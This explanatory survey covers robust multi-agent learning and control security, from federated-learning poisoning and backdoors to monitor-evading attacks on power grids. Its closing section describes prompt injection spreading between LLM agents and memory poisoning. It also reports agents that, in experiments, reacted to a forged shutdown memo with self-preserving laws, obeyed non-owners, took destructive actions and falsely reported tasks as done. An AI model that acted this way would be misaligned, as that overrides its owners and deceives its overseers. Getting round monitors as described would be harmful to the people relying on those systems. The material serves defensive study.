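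Ruan and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight. For any κ, they construct a training problem and an aggregation rule for which an error of this order remains however long training runs. A particular rule may still do better on a particular problem. The theorem doesn't cover methods that judge updates against a clean dataset on the server, but Ruan and colleagues point out that such a dataset often doesn't exist.

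Robust rules can worsen results when every agent is honest. If the fifth depot had been honest and sent 1.0, the mean would have been 1.8, but the median would still have returned 1.0. When Ruan and colleagues had 17 honest agents with very different data train a model to recognise handwritten digits, every robust rule they tested did noticeably worse than plain averaging. Raising f as a precaution therefore makes the model worse in every round without an attack, especially for agents with unusual data.

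One way around the limit is to share less of the model. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026), agents jointly train a common part that turns raw data into useful features, while each agent fits its own final part. Once these final parts are fitted, honest agents agree on how to change the common part, except for errors that shrink with more rounds and more data. The icy depot could then keep its longer braking distances in its own part, where the server's rule can't discard them. This only works if the depots have a common part to learn.

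### Lies within the honest spread

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch et al., 2019) showed that small changes to updates can also get past the defensive rules used in training. Malicious agents estimate the mean and spread of the honest updates and shift each parameter slightly, so that some honest updates look more unusual than the false ones.

Suppose five honest agents send −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for one parameter, so their mean is 0.1 and the parameter should rise slightly. Two bad agents both send −0.3, which one honest agent also sent. The median of all seven updates is −0.1, and so is the trimmed mean with f = 2, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction. Krum does even worse, selecting −0.3 because the three identical updates get the lowest scores.

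For the median and the trimmed mean, −0.3 does exactly as much damage as −20 would, and it doesn't stand out when a server checks for odd values. Krum would have rejected −20. Real models have thousands or billions of parameters, and the bad agents can repeat the shift for each one in every round.

Ruan and colleagues included this attack in tests with 17 agents, four of them Byzantine, in which the honest agents had very different data and very noisy gradients. They also tested agents that trained on wrong labels and agents that reversed the sign of their updates. Momentum helped against all three attacks, on digits and on a harder set of colour photographs. Every robust rule still did worse than a hypothetical server that knew which agents were honest and averaged only their updates. Momentum makes honest updates more alike, which limits how far a false update can differ from them without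 standing out, but it can't remove the differences that come from the agents' data.

### Learning without a server

When agents have no server, each of them has to apply a robust rule to whatever its neighbours send. Gaucher and colleagues apply the rule F to the differences between an agent's parameters and its neighbours' parameters:

xᵢ⁺ = xᵢ − η · F(xᵢ − xⱼ, for all neighbours j)

Here η is a step size. If agents instead replaced their parameters with a robust average of their neighbours' parameters, that average would be a biased estimate of the overall mean in a network with few links.

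Their guarantee depends on μ₂, the algebraic connectivity of the network of honest agents, which measures how hard it is to divide that network into weakly linked parts. If all links have equal weight and each honest agent has at most f Byzantine neighbours, the guarantee requires 2ρf ≤ μ₂, where ρ measures the error of the rule F. Gaucher and colleagues provide a practical rule with ρ = 2, so tolerating one Byzantine neighbour per honest agent requires μ₂ to be at least 4.

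Seven robots that all hear each other meet this condition when one is Byzantine, since μ₂ is 6 for the six honest robots. On the depot's loop, μ₂ is only about 2.27, so the guarantee doesn't apply. A trimming filter can bring the honest robots on that loop to agreement despite one Byzantine robot, but Gaucher and colleagues also require the honest agents to end up closer to their original average than they began.

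More rounds of averaging can make the result worse. Each round brings the honest agents closer together, but the Byzantine agents also pull the honest agents' average slightly away from its starting value. For the seven fully linked robots, one round is certain to reduce the honest robots' mean squared distance from their original average to at most two thirds of its starting value. After many rounds the honest robots agree, but the squared error of their common value could be as high as about 20 times the original variance. With 99 honest agents and one Byzantine agent, the limit is about 6% of the variance. These are upper bounds, and an actual attack may do much less damage.

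*Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) proposes to eliminate the remaining error by identifying the Byzantine agents statistically. Any such method must assume something about what honest data look like. Otherwise, a Byzantine agent can behave exactly like an honest one with unusual data, as in the theorem by Sundaram and Gharesifard.

### How serious poisoning is in practice

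In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts an agent's training data, while in model poisoning the attacker changes the agent's update directly. An agent with poisoned data still follows its training rule, so an inspection of its software finds nothing wrong. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (2023) reports that recent studies found model poisoning to be the more serious threat. Model poisoning lets the attacker choose any update, whereas data poisoning can only produce updates that some dataset would produce.

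Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, questioned how much of this research applies to deployed systems. They studied untargeted attacks, which aim to make a model worse overall. They designed stronger attacks than earlier researchers had used and tested them against simple defences on three benchmark datasets. They concluded that the field had misconceptions about the danger and needed more realistic assumptions. Two of the four authors worked at Google, so they knew production systems well but also had a stake in what they found.

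Much of the disagreement is over the share of agents that an attacker can control. Suppose an attacker has taken over 1,000 phones out of a million, and the server picks 100 phones at random in each round. Each round then has about a 9.5% chance of including at least one bad phone. If the server also shortens any update longer than 1 to length 1, a single bad phone can shift the mean by at most 0.02 from what it would have been with an honest phone in its place. Ruan and colleagues made 4 of 17 agents bad, or about 24% in every round.

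A low share of compromised phones is plausible only if the phones don't all run an app with the same flaw. Privacy measures can also make it harder to limit an attacker's share of the updates. Ma, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trusted AI in Multiagent Systems* that averaging doesn't require the server to know who sent an update, so agents can submit updates anonymously. An attacker could then submit many updates unless something else limits each agent to one.

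The reassuring results for large systems don't apply to the five depots, because one bad depot is 20% of the group and takes part in every round. With the same limit on length, it could shift the mean by up to 0.4.

Attacks can also be targeted. A model with a backdoor behaves normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen, so its average accuracy stays high. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, cites papers on both sides of an earlier dispute about backdoors. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* found that simple defences, such as limiting the length of updates, worked well against the attacks it tested. In response, *Attack of the Tails* presented backdoors for rare inputs. Few honest agents have these inputs in their data, so few can correct the model's behaviour on them. The icy ramp is such an input, and a median that ignores the one depot with honest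 data about ice would make a backdoor for it easier to keep in place.

### When agents learn by acting

In reinforcement learning, agents learn from the rewards or costs of their own actions. In a common form, Q-learning, an agent estimates the long-run cost of each action in each state, called its Q-value, and then chooses the action with the lowest one. Several robots may want to minimise their average cost although each sees only its own. They can do so by combining learning with the averaging rule:

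Qᵢ(t+1) = Qᵢ(t) − β · Σⱼ (Qᵢ(t) − Qⱼ(t)) + α · (cᵢ + γ · V′ᵢ − Qᵢ(t))

Here Qᵢ is robot i's estimate for the action just taken, cᵢ is the cost it just observed, and V′ᵢ is its lowest Q-value in the next state. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives later costs less weight. The β term pulls the robot's estimate towards its neighbours' values, and the α term pulls it towards the robot's own experience.

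A false value enters through the β term. Neighbours then pass it on to their own neighbours, and V′ᵢ carries it back to earlier states. Suppose crossing a junction carries a penalty of 10 by the short lane and 14 by the long one, and a false message raises the robots' estimate for the short lane to 30. The robots now prefer the long lane, so the estimated penalty for crossing the junction rises from 10 to 14. With γ = 0.9, this adds 3.6 to the estimated penalty for every action that leads to the junction, and the robots may start to avoid the junction too.

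The bad agent may simply be selfish. In *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021) cite their earlier finding that one self-interested agent can lead all the others to learn policies that serve its goal, no matter how badly the team does. They study actor-critic learning, in which each agent has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the long-run reward.

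Trimming extreme parameters limits the damage, but a Byzantine agent can still shift individual parameters within the accepted range and make certain features look more valuable than they are. Figura and colleagues therefore have each agent convert a neighbour's whole list of parameters into one number, the neighbour's apparent estimation error. The agent trims these numbers instead of the parameters, so a Byzantine neighbour can influence only one number at a time.

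The honest agents' policies provably approach a bounded region around a local optimum if each honest agent has at most H Byzantine neighbours, the network is (2H + 1)-robust, and the Byzantine agents' own behaviour eventually settles down. This doesn't guarantee that the honest agents reach the optimum itself.

### What the 2026 algorithms prove

Two papers from 2026 claim that agents can reach the same result under attack as they would without one. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, April 2026) explains why earlier filters fall short. An agent may discard a neighbour's value while the neighbour keeps the agent's. Their changes then no longer cancel out, so the group drifts away from its average even if the filter catches every false value.

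Their remedy is to compare copies of each message. Each agent sends its Q-value to its neighbours in the first round and relays the values it received in the second. An agent uses another's value only if at least 3F + 1 identical copies arrive, where F is the number of links an attacker can corrupt in each round. Corrupting a link can change the messages in both directions, so the attacker can plant a false value with up to 2F agents in the first round. It can then alter F more copies on their way to the receiver in the second, for at most 3F false copies.

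To make sure that enough true copies arrive, any two agents must have either no routes of one or two links between them or at least 6F + 1. The pairs with enough routes must also connect the whole group. A computer can check both conditions quickly even for large networks, which it can't do for r-robustness. If both conditions hold and the agents keep trying every action in every state, every agent's Q-values converge to the optimal ones with probability one.

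Meeting the condition takes many links. For F = 1, two agents need seven routes between them, but a network of seven agents provides at most six, even if every agent is linked to every other. Lee and Panagou's construction for ten agents uses 42 of the 45 possible links.

The researchers tested that network on six tasks, each needing a pair of robots. In each round, an attacker inserted a Q-value of 10,000 on one random link. With an older filter, the agents chose the wrong pair for four of the six tasks. With the new method, they chose the same pairs as they did without an attack.

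*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, September 2026) extended the approach to actor-critic learning. For F = 1, it is now enough for any two agents to have either at least three routes between them or none, and the construction for ten agents needs only 24 links. However, F here counts corrupted messages in one direction over both rounds together, whereas one attacked link in the April paper could corrupt four messages. Tolerating four corrupted messages under the September definition would require nine routes, so much of the apparent improvement comes from assuming a weaker attacker.

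The depot's loop also fails the new condition. Robots 1 and 3 have two routes between them, their direct link and the path through robot 2, but the condition requires either no routes or at least three.

The September proof covers critics that are weighted sums of fixed features. It shows that the policies settle at an equilibrium that could also arise without an attack, though these policies aren't necessarily the best. In simulations, ten agents learned to form a circle using small neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover. For F = 1 and F = 2, their rewards matched those of a group that wasn't attacked, while two older methods did worse. Lee and Panagou built the test networks to meet their condition.

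Both papers assume that every agent is honest and that only the links are under attack, although they have "fully Byzantine-resilient" in their titles. Lee and Panagou state this assumption and note that exact learning is generally impossible when agents themselves are Byzantine. If robot 7 reported false costs, its neighbours would relay them unchanged along every route, so the copies would match.

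If an attacker can tamper only with the links between agents, digital signatures would also expose altered messages and work on any network. Signatures can't recover a message that an attacker blocks, so relayed copies are still useful where links may fail in only one direction.

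## Keeping the group's feedback loop stable

When a robot adjusts its speed to match its neighbours, it changes what they measure, and they adjust in turn. This is a feedback loop, because an agent's output comes back to it as input. The loop is stable if small disturbances die out and unstable if they grow. Filters, votes and signatures check the messages that agents exchange, but a loop can become unstable even when every message is true.

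### One robot too many

Suppose n robots all hear each other and use the depot's averaging rule with step size ε. A robot's differences from the others add up to n times the distance between its speed and the group's average, which stays the same from round to round. If dᵢ(k) is robot i's difference from the average in round k, then

dᵢ(k+1) = (1 − nε) · dᵢ(k)

Disagreement dies out only if the factor 1 − nε lies between −1 and 1, so ε must be between 0 and 2/n. If the factor is negative, every robot overshoots the average, and the fast robots become the slow ones in the next round. The table shows what happens with a step size of 0.19.

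| Robots | Factor per round | A gap of 1 m/s after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.33 | 0.00002 m/s |
| 10 | −0.90 | 0.35 m/s |
| 11 | −1.09 | 2.37 m/s |

The eleventh robot works correctly and follows the same rule as the others, but adding it makes the group diverge. Removing any one of the eleven would stop the swings, so an engineer who took out a robot at random might wrongly conclude that it was defective. An attacker could cause the same failure just by adding a member that follows every rule.

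Olfati-Saber and colleagues give a stricter limit than 2/n, which is one divided by the largest number of neighbours any robot has. For seven fully linked robots it is 0.167, so it would have ruled out 0.19 from the start. But this limit also falls as the group grows. If a depot chose a step size of 0.16 for seven robots and never revised it, the group would become unstable at thirteen robots.

### Late measurements

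Delay tightens the limit because a robot may correct a difference that it has already corrected. Suppose each robot's sensor measures its neighbours' speeds relative to its own and delivers the result one round late. The rule becomes

dᵢ(k+1) = dᵢ(k) − nε · dᵢ(k−1)

and disagreement now dies out only if nε is below 1. For seven robots, the largest safe step falls from 0.286 to 0.143, and a delay of two rounds lowers it to 0.088. With a step size of 0.19 and a delay of one round, the seven robots no longer converge, and their swings grow by about 15% per round.

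The depot's original loop has the same weakness. If measurements are one round old, its step-size limit falls from about 0.32 to 0.16, so the robots would diverge at their usual step size of 0.2.

Robots that receive speeds by radio can instead compare their neighbours' old speeds with their own current ones. The depot's loop then settles again at 0.2. Seven fully linked robots still fail at 0.19, because their limit in this version is 1/6. They agree with each other, but their common speed swings more and more widely after any small disturbance, so an alarm that checks only for disagreement would not go off.

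An attacker who can delay messages can destabilise a group without forging anything. A delayed message still has a valid signature, so checking the signature alone doesn't reveal the delay. Timestamps help if robots ignore old messages or reduce their step size when they receive them. With smaller steps, the group can tolerate more delay but takes longer to agree.

### Errors that grow along a line

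A platoon, or line of vehicles that follow each other, can amplify a disturbance even if each vehicle is stable on its own. For example, each follower might try to keep a fixed distance from the vehicle ahead by accelerating at 1 m/s² for every metre that the gap is too long, plus 1 m/s² for every 1 m/s that the vehicle ahead is faster. A single follower using this rule settles at the fixed distance behind a leader that drives at a constant speed.

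If the leader's speed swings regularly at ω radians per second, the follower's swing is larger by the factor

√((1 + ω²) / ((1 − ω²)² + ω²))

This factor is above 1 for every swing that takes longer than about 4.4 seconds. At ω = 1, or one swing every 6.3 seconds, it is 1.41. The tenth follower's swing is then 1.41¹⁰, or 32, times the leader's, so a variation of 0.1 m/s at the front would become 3.2 m/s at the back. The depot's robots don't drive that fast, so they would stop or collide first. In a test with two robots, a swing of 0.1 m/s in the leader's speed would produce a swing of only 0.14 m/s in the follower's.

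The depot can keep any swing from growing by letting the gap increase with speed. With these settings, an extra 0.73 seconds of driving distance between vehicles is enough. At 2 m/s this adds about 1.5 metres per gap, so fewer robots fit on the track. Alternatively, the leader can broadcast its speed to the whole line, but then every follower depends on a single message.

A hijacked leader could exploit the amplification just by varying its speed slightly at the right frequency while reporting its true speed. A worn gearbox would do the same damage if it caused the same variation.

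### Attacks that look like normal behaviour

The problems in these examples are visible in the measurements, but a more capable attacker can push a system towards failure while its sensor readings look normal.

Grid operators estimate the state of their network from meter readings. Suppose a cable carries 10 megawatts into a junction and two branches carry 6 and 4 megawatts away. If the first meter reads 13, the readings for power in and power out differ by 3, which is called the residual. The operator can tell that something is wrong but not which meter is at fault, because the first reading could be 3 too high or one of the others 3 too low. If an attacker raises the first reading to 13 and the second to 9, the residual is zero again.

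Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that attackers can construct such combinations even with limited resources. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) give the general condition in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*. If x is the system's state and y = Cx are its readings, a check of one set of readings can't detect false data when the changes to the readings equal Cx′ for some state x′. In the example, the changes of 3, 3 and 0 meet this condition because the readings would change by the same amounts if 3 more megawatts flowed in and out through the first branch.

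Checking one set of readings also can't detect an attack on the physical system. If someone shuts down a generator, the meters correctly measure the new flows, which are still consistent with each other. To detect the attack, a monitor has to compare how the readings change over time with how the system normally changes.

Such a monitor is harder to deceive, but an attack can still escape it. Pasqualetti and colleagues call an attack undetectable if the system could have produced the same readings without any attack, perhaps from a different starting state. For a linear system, such an attack exists if and only if some number s, some attack g and some non-zero state x satisfy

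(sI − A)x = Bg and Cx + Dg = 0

Here A describes how the system changes by itself, I is the identity matrix, B shows where the attacker can push the system, and D shows which readings the attacker can alter. The attack grows or fades at the rate s. The first equation ensures that x is a motion the system can follow under the attack, and the second ensures that the attack's total effect on every reading is zero.

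For example, two water tanks might share one gauge that measures their combined contents. If an attacker pumped all the water from one tank into the other, the gauge would not move, and its reading would still be correct. A gauge on each tank would rule out this attack, because any change in either level would appear in a reading.

An attacker who also controls the readings can hide more. Suppose the attacker makes robot 7 accelerate by an extra 0.1 m/s² and subtracts the extra distance, 0.05t² metres after t seconds, from its reported position. After ten seconds, the robot is 5 metres ahead of the position reported to the depot, but the reports are consistent with a normal journey.

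Pasqualetti and colleagues designed an undetectable attack that destabilises a model power grid with three generators, and another that steals water from a reservoir in a model supply network. They assume that the attackers know the whole system and its exact state at every moment, which few real attackers do. Errors in an attacker's model would leave traces in the readings, but measurement noise can hide an attack that doesn't exactly meet the condition for being undetectable.

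### Sensors, test signals and changed models

Adding a second meter to each branch of the junction forces the attacker to falsify at least three readings, instead of two, to keep the readings consistent. It also lets the operator identify a single false meter, which was impossible before. This follows a general result by Pasqualetti and colleagues that an attack on k components can escape identification whenever some attack on at most 2k components can escape detection. The new meters help only if the attacker can't alter them too, so they need separate passwords and preferably a separate communication link.

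Making better use of existing sensors may be cheaper than adding new ones. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) notes that a monitor that uses the system's dynamics performs better than one that checks each set of readings separately, possibly with fewer measurements.

A secret test signal can reveal a replay attack, in which an intruder plays back recorded normal readings while disturbing the system. The depot could add small random changes to robot 7's speed commands and check for their effect in the robot's reported positions. A recording from an hour ago wouldn't show the effect of the current changes. Pirani and colleagues call this method physical watermarking, and note that it makes control slightly worse because the commands are no longer the best ones.

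The test signal doesn't expose an attacker who subtracts the extra distance from robot 7's reports. In a linear system, the readings are the sum of the test signal's effect and the attack's effect. The attacker cancels only the attack's effect, so the test signal appears in the reports exactly as the depot expects. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that no added signal, however secret, changes which attacks are undetectable.

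Changing the system can expose such an attacker. Suppose the depot secretly changes robot 7's motor settings so that every command has 10% more effect. The attacker's push now moves the robot 5.5 metres in ten seconds, but the attacker still subtracts only 5, so the depot can notice the remaining half a metre. Pirani and colleagues list this approach, known as moving target defence, among the ways to prevent attacks. It fails if the attacker can learn the new settings, and the group must remain stable under every setting the depot uses. With eleven fully linked robots, for instance, a random step size must never exceed 0.18.

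### When a learned controller leaves its training data

All of these calculations need a formula for how the controller responds, which a learned controller may not have. Its behaviour in one range of conditions also doesn't determine its behaviour in another.

Microgrids are small power networks that can run separately from the main grid. *From Pixels to Policies* (Dán, 2025) describes two layers of control for microgrids whose sources connect through inverters, which convert the sources' output to alternating current. In the lower layer, each inverter uses droop control, which lowers its voltage or frequency slightly as its load rises, so that inverters share the load without exchanging messages. The upper layer returns voltage and frequency to their targets. Engineers have used conventional controllers for the upper layer and, more recently, groups of agents that learn together. Learning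 is attractive because the network's behaviour is complex and engineers may not know it fully.

Suppose a learned controller was trained only on voltage errors of up to 2%, and in that range it corrects half the error at each step. Beyond 2%, where it has no training data, its correction happens to grow by 4 percentage points for every extra point of error.

The controller corrects a 3% error by 5 points. This leaves an error of −2%, which is back in the familiar range, and the error then fades. It corrects a 4% error by 9 points, which leaves an error of −5%. The next two corrections take the error to 8% and then −17%. In a real microgrid, protective relays would disconnect equipment before the error grew that large. Tests with errors of up to 3% would have shown nothing worse than one overshoot.

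Even without an attacker, a lightning strike, a newly connected inverter or a sudden loss of load can push a microgrid outside the range of conditions its controller was trained on. An attacker can cause the same response by sending the controller a false voltage reading. Dán points to a 2023 study by Shereen and colleagues on attacks against learned upper-layer control in microgrids that run separately from the main grid.

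Engineers can limit the damage by capping the controller's output. A cap equal to the measured error would let the controller remove the 4% error in one step. But the cap must account for the number of controllers. If five inverters each corrected the full error in the same voltage, they would turn a 4% error into a −16% error, for the same reason that an eleventh robot destabilised the convoy. Capping each inverter's correction at one fifth of the error would prevent this, but it would not protect against a false reading.

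Another defence is for agents to predict each other's actions and raise an alarm when a neighbour behaves unexpectedly. Dán explains that an attacker who knows the predictions and the alarm threshold can look for harmful actions that keep the expected score in the normal range. This resembles the undetectable attacks on linear systems, but no known equation determines in advance whether such an attack exists. In one of Dán's tests, a team under attack won no games with standard training and 36% of games with detection and response, while an idealised "oracle" version won 75%.

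### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in the most severe European blackout in over 20 years. It affected 55 million people and was the first major blackout caused by excessive voltage, according to *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026). ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, set up a 49-member panel to conduct the official investigation. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attributes the collapse to a combination of factors.

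The failure involved reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the local voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage. Long power lines do both, but they absorb more than they supply when heavily loaded and may become net suppliers when lightly loaded, so the voltage tends to rise when less power flows.

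The grid began to oscillate at 12:03, about half an hour before the blackout. Bialek traces this first oscillation to the controls of one renewable plant. A second began at 12:19, with generators in Iberia swinging against those in eastern Europe. The Spanish operator reconnected ten lines, reduced exports to France and disconnected some reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. These measures damped the oscillations, but they also raised the voltage and used up the safety margin in the feedback loop that controls it.

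Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts. They operated at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed rose and fell with their output, regardless of the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that the cut made the plants absorb about 100 megavars less reactive power when the voltage was already rising.

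At 12:32:57, 355 megawatts of generation near Granada disconnected, which removed another 165 megavars of absorption. The voltage on the 400-kilovolt network there was 417.9 kilovolts, well below Spain's upper limit of 435. Albustami and Taha explain that protective relays often measure the voltage inside a plant or behind a transformer, where it can differ from the voltage operators monitor. Another 1,655 megawatts of generation disconnected at 12:33:16 and 12:33:17. By 12:33:21, all alternating-current links to France and Morocco were disconnected.

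Albustami and Taha describe the collapse in terms of two competing feedback loops. Voltage control counteracts a rise in voltage, while each plant that disconnects stops absorbing reactive power, which pushes the voltage higher for the plants that remain. The stabilising loop was too weak and too slow because some conventional generators absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, renewable plants didn't regulate voltage at all, and staff had to switch reactors by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and staff couldn't connect the rest manually in the final 38 seconds.

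The automatic defence plan disconnected customers to balance supply and demand, but ENTSO-E found that it could not stop a collapse driven by overvoltage. More inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating generators, wouldn't have prevented the loss of synchronism either, according to the final report, quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*.

No investigation has found an attack. The Government of Spain (2025) reported that more than 75 people examined the operator, the control centres and the generating plants, and found no evidence that a cyberattack caused the blackout. They did find security weaknesses that could matter in future. The blackout can be explained physically without an attacker, which strengthens the conclusion that a cyberattack didn't cause it.

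The blackout was a coordination failure, although not every plant followed its rules. Some generators absorbed too little reactive power, some plants had protection settings that differed from the requirements, and the government concluded that some disconnections were apparently improper. Other plants followed their rules and still made the problem worse. Spain's rules required the fixed power factor, whereas Portugal and Great Britain use renewable plants to control voltage.

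### The attacks in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. CERT Polska, the country's national incident-response team, describes the methods in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. Each farm had an internet-facing access device that didn't require a second form of identification. Once inside, the attackers used default passwords to log in to the control equipment. They uploaded corrupted software that made some controllers restart endlessly. They also deleted files on other controllers and reset communication devices to unreachable addresses. At two sites, they disabled protection and control relays.

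The distribution operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating because the local equipment that converted and delivered the power didn't depend on the lost connection. CERT Polska adds that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, and that the grid would have remained stable that day even if all 30 farms had stopped generating.

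The same attackers tried to erase data at a large heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers, but security software blocked them. In August, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed another attack in the campaign, on a smaller plant that supplies heat to 50,000 people. Until then, the campaign seemed to have stopped no generation. The attackers entered through a private mobile network whose settings let any connected device contact any other. They shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system, which interrupted the plant's combined production of heat and electricity. Staff reacted quickly, so the outage was short and customers kept their heating.

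| | Iberia | Polish wind and solar farms | Smaller Polish plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | None found | Yes | Yes |
| What failed | Voltage control | Communication and remote control | A turbine and water treatment |
| Effect on electricity | Blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal | None | Short interruption at one plant |

The attackers in Poland destroyed equipment at the farms openly, and needed only default passwords to do it. Such sites need new passwords and a second form of identification more urgently than a monitor for attacks that imitate normal behaviour.

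CERT Polska's finding about the 30 farms applies to the Polish grid as it was that day. In Spain at 12:32:57, with the voltage already rising, the loss of 355 megawatts was enough to start the final series of disconnections. To estimate how much damage an intruder could do at a group of sites, an operator should therefore calculate the effect of losing them both on an ordinary day and when the grid is close to its limits.

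## Securing agents that exchange written messages

The attackers in Poland had to log in before they could change how a controller behaved. When an agent runs on a language model, an attacker may only need to get it to read something. Suppose the depot adds four such agents. A mail agent reads messages from suppliers, a planning agent schedules the robots, a purchasing agent orders parts, and a dispatch agent sends the robots their routes. An attacker posing as a supplier then sends an email with an instruction to cancel all orders for brake pads. If the mail agent copies that instruction into its summary and the purchasing agent follows it, the attacker has cancelled the orders without logging in.

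Engineers call this use of planted instructions prompt injection. The owner's instructions, the email and the other agents' messages all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish an order from a quotation. The damage depends mostly on the permissions of the agent that reads the sentence.

The purchasing agent is now compromised, although its software and password are unchanged. It can also pass the instruction on to other agents, so the number of compromised agents can grow while the system runs. This makes it hard to justify any fixed f.

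### How planted text spreads

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which self-copying prompts spread between email assistants without any user clicking on anything, because each assistant read the prompt and sent it to its own user's contacts. *Prompt Infection* (2024) simulated this kind of spread in towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. The agents had separate memories, so planted text could spread only through conversation. Each agent recalled memories based on how recent, important and relevant they were. The model rated their importance, so text it rated highly was more likely to be recalled.

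If each agent that adopts a planted message sends it to c others, and each of them adopts it with probability p, one compromised agent produces an average of R = cp new ones. In a large network with c = 4 and p = 0.2, R is 0.8, and the message reaches an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first, before it dies out. With p = 0.3, R is 1.2, and the message can keep spreading.

Memory raises R even if the agents are no easier to deceive. An agent that keeps the message and sends it to four new contacts in each of three sessions has an R of 2.4 instead of 0.8. Shared models add to the risk. If all the agents run on one model, an average p of 0.2 could mean that one planted text in five works on every agent, and that text would have an R of 4.

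### Memory that outlasts the attack

An agent can also store a harmful rule when no attacker is involved. *MemSecBench* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which an agent saves a temporary instruction without its context and so turns it into a permanent rule. For example, if a depot worker writes "skip the brake test today, the rig is broken", the planning agent might remember only "skip the brake test".

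*MemHarmBench* (2026) distinguishes storing a rule from acting on it. Counting every stored rule as a successful attack overstates the harm, while looking only for harmful actions misses rules that haven't yet had an occasion to apply. *MemSecBench* also tests whether someone can remove the planted content without losing the legitimate memories around it.

*When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) studies teams of agents that keep a record of tasks they have solved. A malicious member can attach misleading content to one of these tasks. The content may affect honest agents much later or never, so a team's good results don't prove that its record is free of misleading content.

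The company Emergence AI observed a delayed effect of this kind in Emergence World 2, an experiment published in September 2026. According to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), eight simulated towns started from the same state, each with ten agents and more than 120 tools. Seven towns used one model each, and the eighth used a mixture. Inc. Russia reports that most towns ran for 16 days, but the mixed town ran for 21, and the town on Grok 4.3 ended on the fourth day when its agents ran out of energy.

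From day four, the researchers sent phishing messages through the mailboxes and notice boards that the agents used every day. In all seven surviving towns, agents recognised the threat and warned the others. Some still used the malicious content, and a few saved it as useful technical information. About 46 hours after the attack ended, one agent tried to open the malicious address again. Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* notes that a check just after the attack could have suggested the problem was over.

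On day 10, the agents received a forged memo that appeared to come from the town administration, saying that people were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI systems, including their town. In every remaining town, some agents acted or published before checking the memo. Within 78 minutes, the Gemini town passed a law to preserve its heritage. Agents in the DeepSeek town issued a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false story kept circulating. On day 13, the researchers offered the agents a tool for reading each other's private notes, labelled as the product of a break-in.

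Techno-Science reports that none of the eight towns withstood all three attacks, although the Grok town had ended before the last two. Emergence AI ran each town only once, so the results don't show how often such failures occur.

### Live agents with real permissions

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents with real email accounts, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, unrestricted use of the command line, persistent memory and the ability to rewrite its own instructions. Each agent shared a chat server with its owner and, in some cases, with other agents and people. For two weeks, twenty researchers made ordinary requests and also tried to break the agents, for example by impersonating people or exhausting the agents' resources.

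The eleven main case studies include agents that obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions on their machines. Other agents got stuck in loops, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. In one case, an agent trying to keep an email secret had no tool for deleting messages, so it disabled its entire email client and didn't properly check whether the information was gone.

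Several agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the computer showed that they had not. A team can fail this way without an attacker, because the next agent starts from a false report.

Some attacks failed. Agents recognised that a malicious broadcast violated policy, refused to help fake an email, and consulted each other about suspicious requests for their configuration files. Agents that communicate can therefore spread warnings as well as unsafe practices.

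People started most of the agents' actions, and scheduled tasks often failed to run, so Shapira and colleagues had little chance to observe agents working together unattended. They also had no comparison group with narrower permissions. Their cases show that these failures can happen, but not how many tighter permissions would have prevented.

### Thirteen designs compared

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, varied the design of the agent team while keeping the tasks the same. They used 100 browser tasks, 160 coding tasks and 44 desktop tasks in which a malicious user asked for something harmful in plain language. The agents could refuse during planning, refuse during execution, carry out some harmful steps or complete the whole task. The researchers measured useful performance on separate ordinary tasks.

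In a star, a coordinator gives orders to agents that don't talk to each other. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a mesh, agents communicate directly and none is in charge. The table shows some of the designs, all running GPT-4o, and the share of tasks each completed.

| Design | Browser, harmful | Browser, ordinary | Code, harmful | Code, ordinary | Desktop, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
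| Single agent | 10.0% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Star, one executor | 5.0% | 83.3% | 14.4% | 60.0% | 2.3% |
| Star, two specialists | 38.0% | 95.2% | 25.6% | 42.0% | 4.5% |
| Star, four specialists | 31.0% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 48.0% | 9.1% |
| Chain, four specialists | 16.0% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 56.0% | 15.9% |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7.0% | 81.0% | 20.6% | 54.0% | 13.6% |
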